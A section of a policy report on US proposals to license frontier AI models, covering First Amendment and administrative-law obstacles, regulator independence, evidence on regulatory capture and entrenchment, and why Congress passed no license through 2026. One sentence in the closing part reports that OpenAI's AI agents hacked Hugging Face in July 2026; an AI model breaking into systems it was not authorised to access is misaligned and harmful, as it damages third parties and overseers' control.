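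1. clear standards for approving or refusing
2. a prompt decision
3. access to a court
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Several of the American proposals would have had trouble meeting the conditions on this list. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had no standard of proof and no deadline, so it did not meet the first two, and the Center for AI Policy's flexible rubrics might not have met the first. A review as long as the FDA's might not count as prompt, especially if a competitor's newer model made the applicant's obsolete in the meantime.

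The fourth safeguard conflicts with the central idea of a license, that the developer must prove its product safe. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring the developer to submit evidence, then making the agency defend any refusal before a judge within a few weeks. Developers would still have to wait before release, which is what advocates most want. But the agency might lose if the evidence were inconclusive, whereas under a drug-style license the application would fail.

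Courts require fewer procedural safeguards when a licensing rule is neutral about content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures for permits to hold large events in a park, because the city was managing the use of space and not judging messages. A license that depended only on computation and security against theft might qualify for this lighter standard, but it would also reveal the least about whether the model was dangerous.

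A pause is legally riskier than a license. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on development could come close to a classic prior restraint, a direct ban on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to justify such a ban because it could not show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop advanced development until a new department was ready, could face the same objection if a court decided that development was protected speech.

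### Why a vague statute would fail

No existing agency could have created a license by itself. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the FAA can regulate it in aircraft, but neither has authority over general-purpose models. NIST writes standards but cannot enforce them. Biden's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant mainly to secure supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher consider that law too weak a basis for restricting releases.

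Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to apply an old or general law to something new. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected an environmental rule that would have pushed power companies from coal toward other sources of energy. It held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of vast economic or political significance, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a model license, given that private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024.

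For 40 years, courts had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

If Congress told a new agency to "license high-risk AI", a developer that was denied a license for a general-purpose model could sue, arguing that "high-risk" meant uses such as medical diagnosis. A judge might agree even if the agency's experts did not. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework defined covered models loosely, which would have invited such a lawsuit if Congress had enacted it as written. The Romney group's threshold of 10^26 operations left much less room for dispute.

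The drawback of precise wording is that only Congress can change a number written into a statute. Congress can avoid this problem by stating plainly that the agency may hold back models and adjust the threshold. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency such discretion expressly. Mark and Scher do not think the statute would have to spell out every policy.

The agency would then have to keep its rules current through a slow procedure. It would normally send a significant draft rule to the White House for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, answer them, and send the final version back for up to 90 more. These stages alone can take eight months, and complex rules may need a comment period of 180 days. At the rate *Certified Safe* estimated in 2024, the computation needed for a given capability would halve in those eight months. The agency would also need evidence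 for the rule it chose, because courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, shorten the comment period or let the agency issue emergency rules before taking comments, but each shortcut would remove a chance to find mistakes. Courts have accepted some urgent rules issued without prior comment, including a 2003 rule that let the FAA revoke the certificates of pilots considered security risks.

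### Could the regulator be independent?

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an "independent oversight body". In American law, this has usually meant a commission whose members the president could remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. That option is probably no longer available, because on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

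The ruling directly concerned one commission, but its reasoning covers officials who exercise executive power, which includes making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. A body that granted and revoked AI licenses would do much the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of such commissions from removal without cause. On the day of the ruling, the Court also upheld this protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's distinct history, but a new AI agency would have no comparable history.

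A body that only tested models and published the results might still qualify for protection, since the Court did not decide the status of offices without executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between an independent tester that cannot stop a release and a licensing agency that answers to the president.

A regulator under presidential control could still run a license. The heads of the FDA and the FAA have long worked inside cabinet departments without protection from being fired by the president. But a president could replace an AI regulator who refused to license a favored company's model, or press one to block a model from a company he disliked.

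CAISI had no such protection. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026).

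Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, before a commission can act. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting. If a licensing commission had too few members in office to vote, no new model could lawfully go on sale, and developers could argue in court that they had been denied the prompt decision that *Freedman* requires.

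## Would licensing have protected the largest AI companies or captured the regulator?

When OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing in 2023, critics replied that the companies wanted protection from competitors. That criticism combines two claims, entrenchment and capture. Entrenchment means that the rule itself keeps out newcomers, because they cannot pay for the tests and lawyers or wait for approval. Capture means that companies gain influence over the regulator, which then sets tests that suit them, approves their models too easily or obstructs their rivals.

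Licensing could entrench the largest companies without industry capturing the regulator, and capture could occur without entrenchment. An honest agency could demand tests so expensive that only three companies could pay for them. A captured agency might approve every application, which would endanger the public but keep nobody out of the market. The remedies also differ, since a fee waiver for small developers would reduce only entrenchment, and a ban on officials taking industry jobs would reduce only capture.

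### Stigler's theory

Both claims draw heavily on a 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He started from the government's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

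Stigler thought that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. A cash subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it, whereas a barrier to entry leaves the profits with existing companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though they carried much more freight.

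In Stigler's account, voters tolerate a rule that favors an industry because each of them loses too little to bother learning about it, while the industry gains enough to fund a campaign for it. The industry offers politicians votes and resources in return. ProMarket (2021) lists the usual forms of this support as lobbying, campaign finance and jobs after politics. Stigler also conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more into such a campaign. Frontier AI fits the description of a concentrated industry well because it has only a handful of leading developers.

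Stigler's statistics did not fully support his conclusion. He tested whether large and urban occupations had obtained state licensing laws earlier than others, and more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. A later essay in ProMarket argues that he overclaimed when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that even a rule that does protect health or safety can burden small companies more than large ones. This version is more useful for judging an AI license because it can be true even if everyone who asked for the license was sincere.

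Stigler also observed that small companies often have more influence over a regulated market than over a free one, because politicians listen to them. People who cite him against licensing tend to leave this out. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An AI license would have come under similar pressure to favor small developers. Altman himself proposed lighter rules for them in his testimony.

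### Who made the accusation

In 2023 the accusation that large AI companies wanted regulation to protect themselves came mainly from people who worked on open models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that lobbyists could use the companies' talk of human extinction to argue for laws that would harm open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of trying to capture the regulation of AI. Meta was publishing the weights of its best models, so it also had an interest in the outcome.

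Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, expected licensing to concentrate power in the few companies and governments that kept access to the strongest models, whatever their intentions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed licensing and a new agency because he expected them to slow innovation and reduce competition. He preferred existing laws and flexible standards.

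The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came later and did not concern a license. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in October 2025 calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

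Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei also rejected the accusation and stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

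Sacks used the word "capture", but the harm he described, damage to start-ups, is entrenchment. There was little evidence for it. California's SB 53, which had become law the month before, doesn't require developers to wait for approval, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups might reasonably have worried about what the next state would pass, but a law that mostly burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors is unlikely to drive them out.

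These exchanges are not enough to establish what the companies wanted. Anthropic might both believe its warnings and profit from them, and Sacks came from an industry that invests in start-ups. The effect of similar rules on small companies in other fields is easier to establish.

### Drugs: fewer new products, and a gain for the largest companies

The 1962 law that required proof of a drug's effectiveness also ended a rule that had let a drug go on sale if the FDA failed to object in time. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the average number of new chemical compounds introduced as medicines fell from 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

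Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, since something else could have caused the fall in introductions. His model predicted the number from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already on the market. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new compounds a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

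Fifteen years of data are a weak basis for such a projection, and drug companies might have become more cautious after the thalidomide disaster even without a new law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain makes that explanation less likely. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Thalidomide had injured babies in Europe, so it should have frightened British companies at least as much.

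Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs, because they lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. His calculation left out drug safety, so it is less relevant to AI, where safety is the main reason for wanting a license. His figures show only that fewer drugs appeared, which could have hurt large and small companies equally.

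In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) compared the FDA's effect on American companies with different research budgets, using trends in British research productivity to separate that effect from other changes. Research productivity collapsed at the smaller companies but fell only moderately at the largest. The largest companies apparently benefited overall, because the sales they gained from weaker competition outweighed their losses in research productivity.

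Thomas's result is the best evidence for entrenchment from any of these fields, and the same mechanism could easily operate in AI because much of the cost of a safety test does not depend on the size of the company. An important difference is that the 1962 law applied to every new drug, including those from small companies, while most proposals for an AI license would have exempted models below a high threshold. The result is a good guide to what would happen if Congress set the threshold low, or left it unchanged while training became cheaper.

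### Medical devices: it is expensive to go first

The FDA also approves medical devices. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) found that, among approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first company to bring out a new kind of device spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than the next one. That implies a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. According to the published version (2017), a delay of that length adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

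A device's technical novelty explained little of the delay. Uncertainty about procedure mattered much more. After the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge the evidence, later companies' approval times fell by about 40 percent. Companies short of money were also less likely to go first, and their share among pioneers was 25 to 52 percent lower than among followers. That pattern fits with higher costs for small companies, but it does not prove that the FDA caused the gap, since such companies may avoid new markets for other reasons.

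The first AI companies to apply for a license would have been OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and perhaps a few others. They would have spent months arguing with officials about what counts as a dangerous capability, and a company that applied two years later could have read the resulting standards. Licensing might therefore have delayed the leaders more than their followers, at least at first. Stern points out that research on drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for early movers. The result for AI would have depended partly on whether the agency published its standards or left each applicant to learn them in private meetings.

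Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effects of the FDA relaxing its requirements for some medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three risk classes. Makers of high-risk devices need clinical trials, and approval costs them $75 million on average. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show only that a product resembles one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. Rogers compared types of device that the FDA had moved from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class with similar types that it had not moved.

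After the FDA moved a type of medical device to a less regulated class, entry by companies with no approved devices rose tenfold, compared with fourfold for companies that already sold another type of device. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced companies, and serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not rise significantly. Harmful incidents became less common when the FDA moved devices from the moderate class to the lowest, where companies lose most of their protection against lawsuits. This gives some support to Hawley's argument in 2023 that the threat of a lawsuit changes how companies behave.

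The tenfold rise comes from devices with an established safety record, which is why the FDA relaxed the rules for them. A new frontier model has no such record, but officials could still move a category of model to a cheaper procedure once they had seen enough of it in use. The 2023 Anderljung paper similarly suggested lifting limits after 12 months on a model whose risks were uncertain.

A barrier to entry can also do more good than harm. American rules required more testing of medical devices than European rules did, and *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) used the difference to estimate how much testing was best. Testing delayed entry and made it more expensive, but it gave doctors and patients useful information. In the paper's model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, and Europe would have gained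 from more testing.

### Data protection: why customers chose Google

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. It is less like licensing than drug approval is, because companies don't need permission under it before launching a product. But its effects show that a rule can favor large companies even without an approval step.

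Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that websites hire to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 websites, using software to appear as a user in France, and recorded which outside companies each site used. One week after the law took effect, the number of these relationships had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the big companies, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

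The likely reason is that a website shares the legal risk if its supplier breaks the rules, and a well-known supplier looks safer. Google and Facebook did not have to lobby for this. Their own business still shrank because the whole market did, according to Johnson in AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back where it had started. Only advertising, the category that regulators criticized most, was still more concentrated, by 6.3 percent. Websites may have gone back to their old habits because regulators had hardly enforced the law by then. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said in a survey that they lacked people, money or technical means.

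Two other studies found effects that lasted longer. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) followed 6,387 websites and found that weekly visits had fallen 5 percent after three months and 10 percent after 18. The losses were largest at the smallest websites and grew as enforcement increased, although nearly a quarter of the websites gained visitors.

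These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to frontier AI, because the GDPR covers a hobbyist with an app as well as Google, while nobody proposed licensing a hobbyist's chatbot. How customers behaved is more instructive. A hospital or bank choosing between a licensed model from Microsoft and an exempt one from a start-up might pick Microsoft's because that choice would be easier to defend if something went wrong. The start-up could therefore lose the sale because of its exemption, even though it would save the cost of a license.

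### A $10 million license

Suppose a license costs every applicant $10 million in tests, paperwork and security checks, and that three developers plan to spend $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion on training a model.

| Training budget | License cost as a share of the budget | With an exemption below $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 0% |
| $100 million | 10% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |

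Without an exemption, the license doubles the smallest developer's costs but barely affects the largest developer's. An exemption removes that added cost for the smallest developer. The middle developer still has to pay, but a company that can raise $100 million can probably raise another $10 million. At that level, the cost of training keeps out far more companies than the cost of the license.

The exemption creates a new problem for a company just below the threshold. A challenger that spends $49 million training a model pays nothing for a license. If it spends $51 million training the next one, it also has to pay $10 million for a license. Some companies would stay at $49 million. France, which has labor rules that start at a certain company size, has an unusual number of companies just below that size. In AI, the companies that stayed below the threshold would be the ones closest to competing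 with the leaders.

A fee proportional to the training budget would make the step much smaller. At 2 percent, the challenger would pay about $1 million and the largest developer $20 million. However, this reduces only the costs paid to the government. The company's own experiments and security measures cost roughly the same whatever its budget, unless the government pays for some of them or shares its testing tools.

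A threshold that is generous at first would also become strict as computing prices fall. If prices halve every two years, as *Certified Safe* estimated, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. The $10 million license would then rise from 10 percent of the training budget to 40 percent, and companies that nobody meant to regulate would need a license.

The $10 million figure may be too low. If a license cost $75 million, the average for approval of a high-risk medical device, the middle developer would need to raise another three-quarters of its training budget. The wait could also cost more than the tests. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose $30 million during a six-month review. A large company would also lose money, perhaps much more, but it could keep selling its previous model.

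Open-weight developers give their models away, so they would have less revenue to cover these costs. A more serious obstacle is that, under tiers like those in the Romney group's 2024 framework, a regulator might refuse them a license that it would grant to a company selling access to the same model. There may be a very good safety reason for refusing, but it would still spare the largest companies from competing with a free product. Ng, LeCun and Howard had a stronger argument on this point than critics who pointed to compliance costs in general.

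### Would companies have steered the regulator?

Regulatory capture has no single definition. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his famous article. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a company that persuades Congress to pass no law has also achieved capture.

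Companies can influence a licensing agency in three main ways. They can lobby the agency and the lawmakers who control its budget, supply knowledge that the agency lacks, and hire its officials or send it their own employees.

Dependence on company knowledge is probably the hardest of these to avoid in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to people who understand the subject, most of whom work for the dominant companies, so capture can happen without corruption. If only OpenAI's engineers can explain how to test for a certain ability, the official test will probably resemble OpenAI's own. A competitor's model with a different design might then fail for reasons that have little to do with safety.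 The FAA depended on Boeing in a similar way, although Boeing did not use its influence over certification to exclude another manufacturer.

The movement of staff between AI companies and the regulator is hard to restrict, because an agency that hired nobody from the industry would know less and depend on the companies even more. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework could include a waiting period before a former official may work for a developer, although a long one would discourage some candidates. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI shows the opposite danger, that a president may treat industry experience as a sign of loyalty to one company.

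Direct evidence about AI is limited. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies were trying to achieve it. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, much of which depends on company money and computing.

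Interviews with 17 people can identify routes of influence but cannot measure how often they work. The study also could not test how a licensing agency would behave, since none existed. Even so, its results fit poorly with Sacks's accusation a year later that a company was frightening governments into regulating too much. The experts mainly feared that companies would persuade governments to regulate too little.

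Agenda-setting might link regulatory capture to protection for the largest AI companies. A company that convinces officials to worry about pandemics and models escaping human control may get strict rules on those subjects and none on copyright, privacy or its own market power. That would be capture even if every warning about pandemics were true. It would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary expert advice, and it can happen with or without licensing.

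Other industries would also try to influence a licensing agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the business of teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, and that all of them could press a central regulator to protect them. The danger would grow if the agency had broader powers. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill only directed officials to study harm to labor markets, but if an agency could refuse a license because of such harm, a profession could ask it to block a model for being good at that profession's work. These groups would have fewer grounds for such requests if licensing covered only the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

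### What supporters of licensing replied

Supporters answered the charge that licensing would entrench the leading companies by saying that those companies would be the first to need a license. Only a few companies could realistically build the future models that Altman wanted to cover, and a start-up that adapted an existing model or made a small one would not have needed permission. This argument is persuasive as long as the threshold for needing a license is updated as the technology advances. It does not answer the complaint that start-ups could lose the open-weight models they use.

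A license can also help an unknown company, because a hospital that has never heard of a developer may trust its model if a federal agency has tested it. Rogers attributes this argument to defenders of the FDA, who say approval gives the public confidence in products from lesser-known companies. His own results count against it, since entry by new companies rose steeply when the FDA relaxed its rules. But buyers already knew those types of device well, and certification may be worth more where customers cannot judge the product themselves.

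Opposition from large companies also complicates the theory that they wanted licensing to keep competitors out. IBM and Google both preferred existing regulators in 2023. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central regulator, but nonetheless observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulation to exclude competitors in recent decades. OpenAI and Microsoft may look like exceptions, but OpenAI later changed its position. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill proposed a stop order instead of a license. If these companies had seen a license as a valuable barrier to competitors, they would have had good reason to keep asking for one.

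Their retreat does not rule out the other kind of capture, in which companies seek weak rules, and that kind can happen without licensing too. If the law gives a testing institute no right to see a model, the institute depends on the developer's goodwill. A developer that dislikes the findings can give the institute less time and access for the next model, or none, so testers have a reason to be agreeable. A licensing agency would have less reason to please developers, because they could not release a model without its approval.

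Published guidance, which shortened approvals in Stern's study, would help with both problems. Newcomers could read the standard without hiring former officials to explain it, and outsiders could see when the agency had bent it for a favored company. An AI agency would have to keep its test questions secret so that developers could not train a model to pass them, but it could still publish the abilities it tests for, the result that counts as a failure and, after each decision, its reasons.

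## Why did Congress pass none of the proposals?

The licensing proposals stalled as outlines or in committee, as did most of the weaker bills, and Congress never voted down an AI license. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying in September 2026 that he hadn't yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor". An explanation therefore has to cover both why the license dropped out of most bills and why Congress did not pass the milder measures that replaced it.

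### Schumer's forums and the 2024 roadmap

On September 13, 2023, the day after the third Senate hearing on licensing, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a separate process. He held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" that autumn with more than 150 experts from companies, universities and civil society. He led the effort with Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich. The process also included the first classified briefing for all senators that dealt only with AI, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

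This working group received the Romney group's licensing framework in April 2024. It published its own roadmap on May 15, two days before the Romney group's deadline for comments.

The 31-page roadmap contained "minimal calls for explicit guardrails", according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*. It asked Senate committees to look further at how existing regulations could apply to AI. It was more specific about funding, urging Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. The head of IBM, which had argued against a new agency in 2023, praised the roadmap. Most other reactions were critical, as the title of Miller and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, indicates.

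The forums probably gave senators a reason to wait. They took up the months when interest in licensing was highest, and the roadmap then sent the subject back to the committees less than six months before an election. ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, said at the time that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely in that Congress.

Even modest bills failed. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, later said that the Commerce Committee had approved seven bills in 2024, on subjects such as technical standards and scholarships, but that they "kind of got stuck" in the session after the election.

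### Altman's second hearing

Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in the 2024 election. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. On May 8, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith testified alongside the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, describes the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

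Cruz asked how much it would harm America in the race with China to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

The wording of the question made that answer likely. It did not mention the license Altman had proposed in 2023, and few witnesses would have defended anything "heavy-handed". Altman's explanation also moved from approval to rules on training data, chip manufacturing and standards that might come too early. If this exchange were the only evidence, one could argue that he had rejected Europe's rules but not his own earlier idea.

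His later answers make that reading hard to defend. When Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe, Altman complained that new OpenAI products reached Europeans late because regulators there had "this long process before a model can go out". A deployment license would impose the same kind of wait. He also told Cantwell that he didn't think the industry needed NIST to set standards, though it could help. The other three witnesses said yes to the same question.

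Altman favored some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He then compared AI to airplanes, which passengers trust without testing them. The comparison fits poorly with his opposition to prior approval, because aircraft designs need approval from the FAA. He supported outside testing when John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, described it as voluntary, and wanted a single "light touch" federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules.

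Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), confirms the change. It does not mention a license or an agency and concentrates on data centers, energy and American leadership. He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. In 2023 he had wanted licensing to begin as developers approached that level, which by his own forecast was close when he stopped asking for licensing.

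Microsoft also changed its position. Smith, who had supported licenses in 2023, now agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". But the companies accepted a decision before release if they made it themselves. Smith said at the same hearing that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that decided whether a model was safe to deploy.

The reason Altman changed his position is harder to establish. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) notes that a different party was in power. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. By then, more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI also had more to lose from a delay. Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind, which would be hard for outsiders to distinguish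 from these other motives.

Something Schatz said before he asked Altman about self-regulation may be more relevant to why licensing failed. He said he didn't think anybody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style pre-approval. Less than five months later, Blumenthal, who sat on a different committee, introduced his testing bill with Hawley, but even that bill did not include a license requirement.

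### The fight over state laws

While Congress waited, states passed their own AI laws, and the companies began asking Washington mainly for preemption, a federal law that would override the state laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

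The vote showed that senators would not block state AI rules for a decade with so few federal rules to replace them. It did not show that they wanted strict federal rules, and Cruz and others who opposed prior approval could still pursue narrower preemption.

Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The administration argued that the country needed a single national policy to keep pace with China. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers in both parties objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order could not block states.

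In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In its framework, the White House preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator, as National Law Review notes. That left little room for the kind of regulator Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first serious bipartisan offer, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but not state rules on how people use them. This would probably have stopped states from creating their own licenses for model development. Their FRONTIER Act, a narrower July 23 bill covering the largest developers, would also have barred new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports.

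On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan reversed this part of the bill with a new version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that she might go ahead without him. The year and a half of bargaining had therefore been largely about whose disclosure and audit rules would apply, and hardly about whether a model should need permission at all.

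### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. In the following weeks, members of both parties proposed bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, the Sanders-Casar ban and a bill on standards for controlling AI agents. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Then, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

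Altman had not resumed calling for licensing, though he had become more supportive of government testing. Earlier that month he had confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's new Astra model, and said that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important. He also noted that the review was voluntary, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

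Trump rejected the calls for regulation on September 14. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. His adviser David Sacks had argued a year earlier that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would benefit from it. The two arguments contradict each other on whether regulation would help or hurt the companies, but both led to the conclusion that Congress should not do what the companies asked.

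House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked him to cancel a planned recess and hold a vote. The House had only that week left before it broke for the midterms. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before but had no quick way to do it.

Democrats then won both chambers on November 3. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

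### What the voters wanted

Cruz had told the 2025 hearing that AI was a "sleeper issue" in the 2024 election and that Americans wanted policies focused on innovation. He cited no poll. The surveys from late 2026 suggest something quite different:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters-Ipsos, October 2026 | US voters | Most thought Congress and the administration were not taking AI risks seriously enough, and supported stronger oversight |
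| October 2026 survey cited by National Law Review | Registered voters | 66 percent wanted more AI regulation |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | People voting in the midterms | 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress |

The first result comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*, the second from National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, and the third from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

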